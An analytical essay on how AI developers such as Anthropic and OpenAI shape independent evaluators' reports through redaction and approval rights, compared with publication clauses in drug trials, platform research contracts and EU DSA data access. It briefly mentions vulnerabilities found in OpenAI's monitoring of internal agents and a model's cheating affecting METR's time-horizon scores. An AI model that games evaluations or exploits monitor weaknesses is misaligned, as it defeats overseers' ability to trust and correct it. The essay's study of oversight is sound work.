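Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a METR team was getting employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic explained that it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it was commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Evaluators would see that information and share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public. 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026) reports that the team had six members with company hardware and office space, and its headline adds that Anthropic had no veto over publication of the risk analysis.

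Three weeks later, METR published a report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It shows how much a developer can withhold without a veto. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

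Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing information. METR wrote that it had been free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said its redactions were aimed at confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

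METR included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret. Bot Mutiny reported that the missing material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

Anthropic's reason is plausible for at least some of the redactions. A rival could learn a good deal from knowing what was slowing down Anthropic's research. It is less obvious how a forecast would help a rival build better models. METR could disagree with a redaction, but Anthropic had the final say.

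Readers could still examine part of the evidence. METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate was 1.4 when models from all developers were included. Other methods of analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, so the published benchmark results are consistent with anything from a slight acceleration to a near tripling of the growth rate.

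METR presumably relied partly on the redacted evidence when it settled on a figure of about two, and readers can't check that part of its reasoning. It acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other researchers might have interpreted it differently, so their review would have been especially useful.

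*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) had argued in September that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. In Cotra's view, readers may have to trust that an evaluator isn't lying, but they should not have to trust its judgement on difficult scientific questions. The November assessment fell well short of this standard, whereas Cotra thought the Hugging Face report had come fairly close, even though METR had not published its prompts or code.

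Cotra also points out that AI companies mainly learn about each other's safety work from public documents, because sharing details privately with a competitor is socially and legally difficult. A redaction that stops rivals from speeding up could also stop them from learning how to make their systems safer. If evaluators publish only a broad verdict, outsiders can't easily tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one.

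Anthropic also narrowed the project partway through by dropping a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, according to Bot Mutiny. METR had not yet reached any conclusion. Anthropic may have had an ordinary reason for the change, and METR disclosed it, so readers at least know that the check is missing.

METR disclosed a conflict of interest. One team member had discussed a role at Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

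### Comparing the cases

| Case | Access | Developer's power over the text | Known cuts | METR's account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Model and its reasoning | Approval right | Checklist details, longer reasoning extracts, context on an interim report | Cuts did not affect conclusions |
| Anthropic's sabotage report, October 2025 | Redacted and unredacted drafts | Anthropic redacted its own report | METR commented on the redactions | Process would not withstand gaming |
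| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Best internal models, their reasoning, company information | Redaction and silent exit, but no approval right | Supporting details | Nothing else important missing, except where noted |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Final and "railfree" versions, raw reasoning, questionnaire answers | Approval right | None itemised | No change to conclusions or tone, but not robust oversight |
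| Hugging Face investigation, August 2026 | Six days on site, about 1,300 transcripts | Redaction | Raw quotations beyond 30, some figures, training context | Nothing else important missing, except where noted; edits to emphasis and tone |
| R&D acceleration, November 2026 | Eleven weeks, about 15 interviews, internal data | Redaction | Most of the most informative evidence | Public must rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal |

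A developer's formal powers are a poor guide to how much it changed a report. OpenAI had an approval right over the GPT-5.6 Sol report, but METR did not change that report's tone. OpenAI could only redact the Hugging Face report, but METR changed its emphasis and tone after OpenAI's feedback. Anthropic reportedly had no veto in November, yet it removed more important evidence than OpenAI is known to have removed under either approval right.

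The subject matter probably explains much of this. A study of how a company does its research consists largely of the company's secrets, while an evaluation of a finished model is mostly test results, many of which stop being sensitive once the model is public. Mandated access that went beyond testing models would therefore probably lead to more redactions, even if the developer had no right to approve the findings.

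These cases can't show how often developers block reports, because if a developer had used an approval right to stop a METR report, an NDA might also have prevented METR from mentioning it. They do show that developer review doesn't remove every unfavourable finding, since both OpenAI and Anthropic let METR publish criticism that they would presumably have preferred to avoid.

For most of the cuts, the only evidence of whether the cuts mattered is METR's own statements, which METR writes while hoping to be invited back. How far readers can rely on a reassuring statement depends on how readily the evaluator would write a worrying one. Suppose that cuts remove something important from 20 of every 100 reports. If the evaluator always discloses this, no report with a reassuring statement is missing anything important. If the evaluator discloses it in only half of those cases, 90 reports will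 carry a reassuring statement, and 10 of them (11%) will be missing something important.

The November assessment is some evidence that METR discloses large losses even when this might put its access at risk, which makes its earlier assurances more believable. The assessment is weaker evidence about smaller losses, because METR chose not to mention some of those individually in May.

METR's record shows little sign of developers using delay to suppress findings. METR published the Hugging Face report ten days after its last day at OpenAI, and the November assessment one week after its staff finished at Anthropic. The gap was longer after a three-week project in which one researcher from METR and one from Redwood tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. METR published the results on 22 October, but they described the system as it was on and before 21 July. The researchers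 had found new vulnerabilities, so some delay for repairs would have been reasonable. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has fixed those affecting production, but METR has not verified this.

Other evaluators may have different experiences. METR has its own funding and a reputation that makes its involvement valuable to developers. A small university group might accept redactions that METR would contest. Anthropic is also using the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, and a consultancy may be more reluctant to criticise a large company that could become a client. The UK AI Security Institute has leverage that METR lacks, because it is part of a government that could legislate if developers stopped cooperating. Apollo Research is also free to explain the terms of its current work inside OpenAI, so its reports could be usefully compared with METR's.

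## What sponsor review has done in drug trials and platform research

METR's cases come from one evaluator and a few developers, and they include only work that was published. Medicine has better records. An ethics committee has to approve a drug trial's protocol, or written plan, before the trial starts, and the protocol often contains the terms on publication. The committee keeps its copy even if the trial never produces a paper. Researchers with access to the committee's archive can therefore compare the rights a company had over a paper with what the authors told readers.

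### Publication clauses in trial protocols

In *Begraensninger i publikationsrettighederne i industriinitierede kliniske forsøg*, the Danish version of a paper in the medical journal *JAMA*, Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2006) examined 44 protocols from 1994–95 for trials that drug companies had initiated. In 22 of them, the sponsor (the company responsible for the trial) owned the data or had to approve the manuscript, and another 18 contained other constraints. According to a blog summary of the *JAMA* version, *Evidence About How Commercial Firms Control the Research They "Sponsor"* (2006), these other constraints included a right to review the manuscript and a requirement that it represent the sponsor's views. The team found similar terms in 44 protocols from 2004.

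All of the 1994–95 trials had led to a publication, so that sample can't show whether sponsors blocked any. *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues, 2016) used a larger sample that included unpublished trials. Six ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada gave the researchers access to protocols approved between 2000 and 2003. Companies had sponsored, funded or supplied 647 of the trials, and 456 of those protocols mentioned an agreement on publication. In 393 of the 456 (86%), the company could review or disapprove manuscripts. Another 39 placed no constraints on the investigators, and the remaining 24 referred to separate documents that the researchers couldn't see.

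The 86% includes both rights to disapprove and rights to review. Kasenda and colleagues had planned to count them separately but merged them because the wording was so ambiguous. The percentage covers only protocols that mentioned an agreement. Across all 647 protocols it is 61%, though some that didn't mention an agreement may have had terms in a separate contract.

Paludan-Müller, Ogden and colleagues (2021), in *Are investigators’ access to trial data and rights to publish restricted*, distinguished a sponsor's right to review drafts from a right to approve them. They used freedom-of-information requests to get documents on 42 Danish trials approved in 2012 and 2013. The sponsor could review drafts in 30 of them. In 13 the investigators had to comply with the sponsor's comments, which amounts to an approval right, and in 14 they could ignore the comments. The sponsor could delay publication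 in 21. The team had to sign confidentiality agreements to see the documents, so it couldn't print detailed examples of the clauses.

| Study | Sample | Trials with a constraint on publishing | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gøtzsche and colleagues | 44 Danish trials, 1994–95 | 40 (91%) | No trial report mentioned the constraint |
| Kasenda and colleagues | 456 Swiss, German and Canadian protocols with an agreement, 2000–03 | 393 (86%) | 177 of the 240 papers from constrained trials did not mention the agreement |
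| Paludan-Müller and colleagues | 42 Danish trials, 2012–13 | 30 (71%) | No consent document told patients |

The constraints were much rarer when an academic ran the trial and a company only helped. Among the protocols with an agreement, Kasenda and colleagues found a right to review or disapprove in 92% of company-sponsored trials, but in 10 of 39 investigator-sponsored ones (26%). Companies had supplied drugs or logistical support to the investigator-sponsored trials. In the later Danish sample, 29 of the 32 trials that companies fully sponsored had constraints, compared with 1 of the 10 that they partly sponsored.

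The number of academic-led trials is small, but the difference matters for mandated access. Researchers who choose their own questions and take no money from the developer are more like these academics than like doctors hired by a company to recruit patients. The companies supplied something the academics needed and usually got no recorded control over the paper in return.

### What readers were told

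Of the 240 published papers from constrained trials in the Kasenda sample, 45 (19%) reported the constraint and 177 (74%) did not mention any agreement. The other 18 suggested that the authors had been free to publish as they liked.

In the trials where Kasenda and colleagues could check, 25 papers suggested that there were no publication constraints, and the protocols contradicted 18 of them (72%). Some authors may have been describing what the sponsor did rather than what it was entitled to do. If a sponsor had a veto and never mentioned it, an author could sincerely write that the decision to publish was the investigators' own. But the team thinks some omissions and contradictions may have been deliberate.

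METR therefore looks unusually open about its terms by the standards of medicine. But METR writes the descriptions itself, and outsiders can't check them against the contracts as Kasenda's team checked published papers against trial protocols.

A company can also influence a paper by helping to write it. Two-thirds of the published papers in the Kasenda sample had at least one company employee as an author, including 14 of the 37 papers whose authors appeared to claim unrestricted publication rights. *Ghost authorship in industry-initiated randomised trials*, a study of 44 trials from 1994–95, found no protocol or paper stating explicitly that the clinical investigators would write or had written the manuscript. A sponsor that drafts the paper has little need for the right to review it. Google DeepMind was in a similar position when its staff wrote up outside testers' work on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

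### The medical editors' rule

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, tells authors to avoid agreements that interfere with their access to all of a study's data, their ability to analyse and interpret it, or their ability to write and publish papers independently "when and where they choose". The rule covers non-profit sponsors as well as companies. Kasenda and colleagues also mention a proposal that editors read the protocol or contract and be free to reject a paper if the sponsor has claimed control over publication.

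A literal reading of "when" would rule out even a short embargo. Kasenda and colleagues are less strict. They accept a delay while a company applies for a patent, or until the main results of a trial at many hospitals are published, because separate papers from single hospitals could confuse readers. They do not think a general appeal to confidentiality justifies restricting or delaying a paper.

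Universities seem to have followed the rule unevenly. Schulman and colleagues surveyed 108 US medical schools and reported in 2002 that the schools routinely took part in company-sponsored research that did not meet the ICMJE's standards. Mello and colleagues surveyed 107 schools in 2004, and about 85% said they would refuse a clause that let a sponsor revise manuscripts or decide whether results were published. This is consistent with the high share of constrained protocols, since a school can refuse a veto and still let the sponsor read the draft.

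The rule also relies on editors finding out about the clause, which most papers didn't mention. It would have even less force for AI evaluations, because evaluators often publish on their own websites, where no editor can reject their work.

### Whether the clauses changed results

None of the three protocol studies measured how the clauses affected the papers. Kasenda and colleagues did not ask investigators whether companies had used their rights, and they say they cannot estimate the effect on content, delay or non-publication.

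By April 2013, about ten years after approval, they had found papers for 240 of the 393 constrained trials (61%) and 28 of the 39 unconstrained ones (72%). Critics of vetoes would expect a gap in this direction. But the comparison is rough because there were only 39 unconstrained trials, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 4 points in favour of the constrained trials to about 26 points against them. A study would need roughly 300 trials in each group to detect a gap of this size reliably.

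Academics sponsored most of the unconstrained trials, while companies sponsored nearly all of the constrained ones. This difference probably doesn't explain the gap, since 60% of both company-sponsored and investigator-sponsored trials in the full sample led to a paper. Differences in the trials' size or subject might explain it.

There is better evidence that company-sponsored research as a whole is skewed. Kasenda and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the direction of a result affected its chance of publication, and in which journal papers differed from the reports that companies had sent to regulators. But a company that sponsors a trial may also design it, own the data and employ some of the authors, so these studies can't isolate the effect of a publication clause. Without a direct test, the evidence doesn't establish whether vetoes distort findings or are harmless.

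A sponsor's power to end a trial early may matter as much as its power over the text. In 23 of the 42 later Danish trials, the company could stop the trial for any reason. Paludan-Müller and colleagues cite a 2010 review which found that trials stopped early for benefit exaggerated the effect by 29% compared with trials of the same treatment that ran to the end. Results fluctuate as data come in, and a trial stopped at a high point reports that high point as its result. A developer that sees interim results and can end an evaluator's access could likewise stop an evaluation while the results look good. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI instead used its early look at METR's findings to widen access.

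### Facebook's data contract

Platform researchers, like AI evaluators, depend on a company for access to its systems. In March 2021, Papakyriakopoulos, Gorham and colleagues at Princeton asked Facebook for its data on political advertising in the 2020 US elections. They recount in *Facebook's Illusory Promise of Transparency* that the company presented them with a "strictly non-negotiable" contract and said the terms followed from its privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). After the team objected, Facebook conceded by email that no law required the terms.

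The team's main objection was to prepublication review. Facebook's *Research Data Agreement* requires researchers to submit drafts at least 30 days before publication, "solely to identify" confidential information or personal data that they need to remove. When the review period ends, the researchers have the right to publish. On its face, this requirement is much narrower than OpenAI's research publications clause, because it has a deadline and gives the company no general right to withhold consent.

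The problem is the contract's definition of confidential information, which covers any non-public information that researchers obtain through the project, including information about Facebook's products, policies and practices, if the company has marked it as confidential or does so in writing within 30 days. The Princeton team wanted to study how advertisers had used Facebook's tools to target voters, so its findings would be information about Facebook's products. The researchers asked whether the company would treat such findings as confidential and got no answer. The contract doesn't specify who decides whether information is confidential if the two sides disagree.

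The Princeton researchers withdrew because they saw no sense in spending half a year on work they might be unable to publish, Papakyriakopoulos explained in Digiday's *Princeton researchers ditch Facebook political ad project*. A Facebook spokesperson replied that hundreds of researchers at more than 100 universities had signed the agreement, and that the company had not rejected any paper in its standard review.

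The company's answer deserves some weight, since a clause that never stopped a paper may have done little damage to the people who signed it. But a company can require cuts without rejecting a paper, and the spokesperson gave no figures for cuts. The company's record of rejections also leaves out the Princeton study, which never took place. Like the artificial heart contract that Stanford turned down, the clause drove away the researchers who cared most about their freedom to publish before they had a draft to submit.

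Facebook's terms were more flexible than it had claimed. The Princeton team learned that another project had negotiated the review clause away. *Investigating Facebook* (Murgia, Criddle and Murphy 2021) reported that in December 2021 the company, by then called Meta, launched a research tool for public data that did not require the contract. Meta kept prepublication review for research on sensitive user data, where the privacy argument for review is much stronger.

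### TikTok's advance copies

When TikTok opened an interface for researchers in February 2023, its terms required them to send the company their papers 30 days before publication. Tech Policy Press' *The Problem with TikTok’s New Researcher API is Not TikTok*, by researchers at New York University, notes that YouTube also asked for advance copies. UCSB DREAM Lab's guide to the interface, *The TikTok API*, describes TikTok's advance copy as a courtesy.

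An advance copy gives the company less power than a right to comment, since the authors don't have to consider its reply. But the company still learns the findings a month before the public does. Tech Policy Press' *TikTok's API Guidelines Are a Minefield for Researchers* describes how TikTok could use the time to re-analyse the work with its internal data and prepare a rebuttal, or give the paper to journalists. Readers benefit from seeing a correct rebuttal early, but the authors can't properly answer one that relies on data nobody else can see.

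Other terms probably threatened the research more. Researchers had to refresh their data every 15 days and delete whatever was no longer available, and they couldn't share the data with anyone checking their work. Suppose a team finds that TikTok recommended 400 videos promoting a dangerous diet, and 150 of them disappear before the paper comes out. The team can publish its count but can no longer produce the evidence for it. An AI evaluator has the same problem when a developer withdraws the model version the evaluator tested. *Harnessing big data hindered by bias* (Bai and Gu, 2026) still lists platforms' terms of service among the constraints on valid and repeatable research.

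### The 2020 election study

Meta agreed to far better publication terms for a large study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. Seventeen outside academics worked with the company's researchers. Meta could reject a study design only on legal, privacy or feasibility grounds, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*.

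*The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, one of the resulting papers, by Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, describes the rest of the terms. Selected academics had the final say over each paper. They took no money from Meta, although the company paid for the research. The team registered its plans before analysing any data. Meta could read papers before publication but could ask for changes only to protect confidential or personal information, and it asked for none to this paper.

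Confidentiality did affect the paper in two places. The team had planned to compare the experimental groups' incomes on a continuous scale but had only three broad income bands, a precaution to keep participants from being identified. It had also planned to report how many minutes a day people used the platforms, but Meta considers those figures sensitive business information and instead released each person's use relative to the average. Readers can still see that some people used Facebook several times as much as others, but they can't work out the minutes. Allcott and colleagues listed both changes, with the reasons, among their departures from the plan.

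The project also had an independent observer, or rapporteur, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin. Wagner sat in on 350 online meetings, held 41 interviews with Meta researchers and members of the academic team, and read drafts, emails and governing documents. Wagner concluded in *Science* in 2023 that the studies were rigorous and trustworthy but that the project, which he called "independence by permission", should not be a model for others (discussed in Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*). Meta said in its announcement, *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023), that the academics had full operational and intellectual independence.

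Wagner's objections had little to do with the text of the papers:

- The academics never held the raw data. They checked code, watched analyses on a shared screen and worked with data that Meta had stripped of identifying details.
- They had to know what to ask for. One team wanted data on who followed whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher remarked that some network data would have been possible. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was evasion or a misunderstanding.
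- Meta steered the order of work. It recommended finishing the experiments first, and its researchers had told Wagner that these were the papers least likely to find large effects. They were also the quickest to analyse, so the advice may have been innocent.
- Meta would not let the academics design new features and test whether they reduced harm. They could only take away or rearrange existing ones.

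The company also controlled its own publicity. When the first four papers appeared, Nick Clegg, then a senior Meta executive, presented them as part of a growing body of research finding little evidence that the platforms alone cause harmful polarisation. Wagner thought some of Clegg's claims went beyond the findings, and *Science* objected too. A ban on censorship can't stop a company from promoting its own interpretation of the results, but it did leave the academics free to disagree in public.

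### The unreported changes to the feed

The most serious challenge to the study came a year later. One of the first papers, by Guess and colleagues, compared Facebook's usual algorithmic feed with a feed that showed the newest posts first, from 24 September to 23 December 2020. The share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed.

In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to the algorithmic feed around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. The "usual" feed in Guess and colleagues' experiment was therefore partly an emergency version, but they had not reported the changes. Using separate Facebook data, Bagchi's team estimated that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% after the election.

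By rough arithmetic, if the emergency changes had cut untrustworthy content by 24% throughout the experiment, the algorithmic feed without them would have had 0.591/0.76 = 78% as much as the newest-first feed, a gap of 22% instead of 41%. If the changes worked only from election day, 51 of the experiment's 91 days, the gap would have been about 32%. In both cases the algorithm would still have shown less untrustworthy content, but the effect would have been considerably smaller. These estimates are valid only if the two teams measured comparable things, and Bagchi and colleagues warn that the measures and dates don't match exactly.

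*Science* published the criticism with an editorial saying that Meta's emergency measures may have swayed the paper's conclusions, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report reposted on Slashdot as *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. Meta was trying to calm its platforms after a disputed election, and there is no sign that it took the measures to influence the study. But the academics' control over the text did not protect the study, because the problem was in the system they were studying. They had registered their own plans, but Meta had no duty to register changes to its feed.

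The correction was possible because another team had a separate route to Facebook's data. Bagchi and colleagues used a data set that Meta had shared with researchers under an agreement and had stopped updating in 2022. Meta did not fund, oversee or review their work. If the election project had held the only data, outsiders would have found it much harder to estimate the size of the error.

### How far the comparison holds for AI models

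The drug-trial evidence exists because ethics committees had the protocols on file. There is no such archive of AI access agreements. Outsiders know about these agreements mostly from evaluators' own descriptions and from excerpts that companies chose to release, so nobody can calculate how many contain a veto or how often papers fail to mention one. A regulator that had to approve access agreements would build up the same kind of archive.

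Trial investigators also choose the number of patients and the main outcome in advance. If the protocol names deaths within a year as the main outcome and the paper reports blood pressure instead, anyone who compares the two can see the change. Evaluations of AI models often have neither a public registration nor a fixed outcome. Testers change prompts and tools as they learn, and they may decide only afterwards how to score odd behaviour. For example, METR's time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR counted cheating, and METR published the figures from both methods. If a developer had persuaded a less careful evaluator to publish only the larger figure, readers would have had no plan to check it against.

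Registration would help with this, but it works best when a team can set its test in advance, as when measuring how often a safeguard fails. A team looking for unexpected behaviour can't do that, and holding it to a plan would discourage it from following up its most worrying findings.

Drug companies also have to send trial reports to regulators, and researchers have used those reports to find journal papers that didn't match them. Few AI evaluations leave a fuller version of the published report with an official. A developer can also change a model, its safeguards or its monitoring during an evaluation, much as Facebook can change its feed during a study, whereas a drug stays the same throughout a trial. Even an evaluator with full control of the report could therefore describe a system that had changed without anyone telling them.

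The other large difference is that assessments of frontier AI models rely more on confidential information. A trial can report whether patients recovered without explaining how to manufacture the drug, and the election study could describe people's behaviour while withholding little more than the minutes they spent online. Meta's right to remove confidential information therefore had almost no effect on the advertising paper, but METR's November assessment lost most of its best evidence because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information.

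## Whether a legal right of access removes the developer's leverage

Facebook could offer the Princeton team a non-negotiable contract because it had no duty to share its data. Companies can also end voluntary access. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) reports that Twitter, now X, withdrew its free research interface in 2023 and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool researchers relied on, a year later. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is the best available test of whether a legal right of access removes this leverage. Its Article 40 obliges online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to give vetted researchers non-public data.

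As written, the DSA removes most of a company's leverage over who does the research and what they publish. The company keeps some influence over which data researchers get, how they get it and how soon. There is little experience yet of vetted researchers publishing something a company dislikes, so this judgement rests mostly on the legal text.

### From application to access

Every EU country has a Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator that handles requests for data. Researchers can apply to the one in their own country or the one where the platform has its main EU base, but only the latter can decide. For most large social platforms that is the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) fills in the procedure, which runs as follows:

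1. The researchers apply through an EU web portal. They describe the data they want, why they need it, who funds them and how they will keep it secure.
2. The regulator has 80 working days to vet them, and can take longer if it gives reasons. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, and need the data to study a "systemic risk" in the EU, such as harm to elections or children, and what the platform is doing about it.
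3. If they pass, the regulator sends the platform a "reasoned request". This is a formal demand that fixes when access starts and ends, and on what conditions.
4. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. According to the text in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*, it may do so only because it doesn't have the data, or because access would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or in the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must also propose another way to give access. The regulator then has 15 days to decide.
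5. A platform that disagrees with the decision has five working days to ask for mediation, which the regulator can decline. If the regulator accepts, the two sides have 20 working days to appoint a mediator and begin, and then at most 40 to reach an agreement. The platform pays. If they fail, the regulator's decision stands.
6. The platform provides the data, along with the documentation that researchers need to understand it.

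The platform can also go to court at any point. According to the law firm Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a platform in Ireland that thinks the researchers are entitled to nothing may have to appeal against the request itself within a short time limit.

Suppose that researchers apply on 4 January 2027, every step takes as long as the standard limits allow, and there are no public holidays. The regulator sends its request on 26 April, the platform asks for changes on 11 May, and the regulator decides on 26 May. The platform asks for mediation on 2 June. The mediation begins on 30 June and fails on 25 August, nearly eight months after the application. Van de Kerkhof's total of 150 working days, in *Unpacking the EU's Digital Services Act Delegated Regulation on Data Access* (2025), is a little shorter because it leaves out the time for requesting mediation and finding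 a mediator.

The regulator could save three of those months by declining mediation. But nearly half of the delay comes from the regulator's own vetting, before the platform has objected to anything. As van de Kerkhof points out, researchers on short-term funding might run out of money before they get the data. A developer might also replace a frontier AI model before researchers get access to it.

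### Who sets the conditions

Under Article 9 of the Delegated Regulation, the regulator determines the technical, legal and organisational conditions of access. Platforms must publish suggested conditions for each kind of data, and researchers propose their own in the application. The regulator considers both but doesn't have to follow either. The regulator's control over the conditions is the biggest difference from the voluntary programmes, where the developer writes the contract and an outsider can only negotiate or decline.

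The regulator must consider the platform's interests, including its trade secrets. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the binding articles, adds that commercial considerations do not automatically justify refusing access. Such considerations can justify changing the means of access.

For example, researchers might want records of how a platform ranked posts during an election, and the platform might object that a competitor could use the records to reconstruct its ranking formula. The regulator would have to assess whether the platform has backed up this claim, how likely and serious the harm would be, and how far the existing conditions reduce it. It might then decide that the researchers should analyse the records on a secure computer and not receive a copy, which would protect the formula and still allow the study to go ahead.

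If a platform objects to a request by claiming that it doesn't hold the data, van de Kerkhof notes, neither the regulator nor the researchers have much opportunity to verify the claim. Platforms must publish a catalogue of their data, but it doesn't have to be complete. Researchers may request data that isn't in the catalogue, if they can guess that it exists.

Platforms can also dispute what counts as data. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, notes that neither the DSA nor the Delegated Regulation defines the word, and finds that platforms read it narrowly, as ready-made sets of anonymised statistics. That reading would exclude much of what a researcher might learn from internal documents. The Delegated Regulation's examples are broader, and include individual users' histories, results of pre-launch tests of new features, and changelogs for content moderation systems.

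Once researchers have applied for access, they have less say than the platform. The regulator must tell them if the platform asks for changes, and may invite them to join a mediation, but van de Kerkhof notes that they have no formal role in deciding the means of access. A platform with a large legal department could therefore persuade the regulator to add conditions that the researchers would have argued against.

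### Where an NDA could come in

The DSA doesn't rule out non-disclosure agreements. The Delegated Regulation lists proposed NDAs among the factors the regulator takes into account when it sets conditions. Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025) says researchers should consider offering one, particularly if they ask for commercially sensitive data.

This gives researchers a reason to offer a broader NDA than necessary. They get no data if the regulator thinks their confidentiality measures are weak, while an overly broad NDA causes problems only later, when they want to publish. A cautious university lawyer might well copy the broad definition of confidential information in a platform's standard contract because it looks safe.

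No clause in the Delegated Regulation gives a platform the right to read, approve or delay findings. It is less clear whether a platform could add such a right by contract. The Regulation bars platforms from imposing their own rules on storing, refreshing or deleting data if those rules could hinder the research, unless the reasoned request includes them. This blocks terms like TikTok's requirement to refresh data every 15 days. Platforms also may not add conditions on how researchers process personal data. Neither prohibition mentions publication.

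Suppose a regulator approves a study of a platform's advertising tools, which involves no personal data. The platform then sends the researchers a contract that gives it 30 days to review drafts and defines confidential information as broadly as Facebook's does. The researchers could argue that the regulator sets the legal conditions and the platform cannot add to them. That seems the better reading. But Matheson lists signing agreements among the steps at the point of access, and a team that has already waited months might sign. A sentence extending the prohibition to publication terms would remove the doubt.

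Under the Delegated Regulation, the regulator must also consider organisational measures "such as internal review processes". In context, this most naturally means checks inside the researchers' own institution. A platform might still cite the phrase to justify reviewing drafts. The regulator would then have to decide whether the review was a security measure or a way to influence the paper.

### The duty to publish

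According to Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, researchers who want vetted status must commit to publishing their results free of charge within a reasonable period after they finish. Article 40(8) makes this commitment subject to the rights and interests of the platform's users under data protection law. It contains no similar exception for the platform's commercial interests, although the conditions of access may still protect particular secrets.

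A team that has committed to the regulator that it will publish its results cannot easily give the platform a right to approve publication. The commitment also helps in negotiations, because researchers can refuse a veto by citing the law, without suggesting that they distrust the company.

The regulator also publishes an overview of every reasoned request, with the platform, the topic, a description of the data and the conditions of access. Readers should therefore be able to see whether the regulator required an NDA. By contrast, most papers from constrained drug trials did not mention the company's rights, and OpenAI's supplier confidentiality clause would have kept such terms secret.

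The overviews work partly as a register of studies. If a team gets data on a platform's treatment of teenagers and no paper follows, outsiders know whom to ask. But an overview doesn't record the team's hypotheses or planned measurements, so outsiders can't use it to check whether the team later switched to a more flattering measure. Refused applications don't get an overview. And the duty to publish begins only when the research is complete, so a team that loses interest or runs out of money before then doesn't have to publish.

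Researchers may be free to publish a conclusion that readers cannot check. Coimisiún na Meán's *Article 40 DSA* (2025) advises that vetted researchers may not share the data with a journal's reviewers, or with any researcher outside their application. Anyone who wants to repeat the analysis has to apply separately. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don’t succeed*, suggest that an ordinary journal article may not be suitable for extremely sensitive data, and that researchers may need new forms of peer review.

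Still, a second team that wanted to check a paper like the Facebook feed study could ask the regulator for access to the same data, and the platform couldn't refuse on the grounds that the team planned to criticise earlier work.

A vetted team that wants more time or more data applies to the regulator, not the platform, so it has less reason to soften a paper to protect its future access. The platform can object to the new request only on the two permitted grounds, neither of which covers dissatisfaction with the team's previous paper.

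### The first applications

Demand looked high before the system opened. The Irish regulator surveyed 116 researchers between March and May 2025, and 103 of them planned a total of 602 applications in the first year. They expected to submit 317 applications within six months for data from platforms based in Ireland, or more than two every working day. Researchers passed the survey on to each other, so it probably reached the most eager applicants. Even a fraction of those applications would be a lot of work for a regulator then responsible for 15 of the 25 designated services.

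One of the first applicants has described what happened. Goanta and Iamnitchi's team of two computer scientists and a legal scholar, from two Dutch universities, wanted TikTok data to study how paid political content spread around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. The Irish regulator refused on 19 February 2026 because they had failed five of seven conditions:

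- They had not proved that they qualified as vetted researchers, because they had submitted documents in a language the Irish regulator doesn't accept.
- They had not explained their independence from commercial interests in enough detail.
- They had not shown that they could meet the security and confidentiality requirements.
- They had not justified the data and time periods they wanted.
- They had not explained well enough what they would make public, given the privacy of TikTok's users.

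TikTok didn't have to object. The researchers had treated the application like one for a research grant, but concluded that it was more like a legal case that a whole university has to prepare. They had also applied before the regulators published much of their guidance. Several of these problems look fixable, so later applicants should do better.

The last reason matters most for publication rights. The regulator reviewed the team's publication plans before the team had seen any data, and found them too vague. Its concern here was users' privacy, but a regulator that disliked a topic could use the same requirement to keep asking for more detail, although it would have to give reasons. Article 40 therefore moves some control over publication from the company to the state. Researchers are probably better off, since the regulator has no sales to lose, but they still need its approval.

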